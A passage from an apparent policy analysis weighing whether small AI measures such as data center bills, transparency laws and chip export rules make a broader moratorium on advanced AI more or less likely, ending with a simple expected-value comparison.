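Supporters of small measures argue that each one makes the next easier, because officials learn how AI companies work and groups with different worries learn to cooperate. A reader who replied to Purser similarly defended the data center bill, arguing that people drawn to it by concerns about jobs or the environment also hear about the risks of advanced AI.

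The history of the moratorium offers some support. In 13 months it went from a demand most people dismissed to a Senate bill, a statewide halt and a string of local victories. Sanders went from a data center bill in March to a ban on superintelligence in September. But the moratorium spread largely because of electricity bills, and Hochul has promoted the use of AI in New York's government while limiting data centers. Sanders may have moved because of the summer's events, including the attack on Hugging Face, and not because his first bill made a ban easier to propose.

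Critics fear that small measures let companies claim the problem is under control. Companies find some of these measures easy to support. On 9 September, six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its head of global affairs wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also wrote that OpenAI would seek global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities", so its support may be sincere. SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, yet AI progress sped up during the year.

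The industry's opposition to other measures is evidence against the critics. Chipmakers would probably not have fought the Chip Security Act if they thought it would only make them look responsible. The longer deadlines suggest a more ordinary risk, that campaigners will spend two years on a small measure and end up with an even weaker one.

This evidence doesn't settle how small measures affect the chance of a pause, but a simple calculation shows how much a measure would have to reduce that chance to do more harm than good. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and a transparency law would lower it by half a point. The law would be worth passing unless it made a pause at least five percentage points less likely. A law that only makes some people complacent probably wouldn't reduce the chance that much while a pause remains unlikely. A law that barred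 states from regulating AI development for three years might, because it would remove a legal route to a pause and some of the motivation for one.
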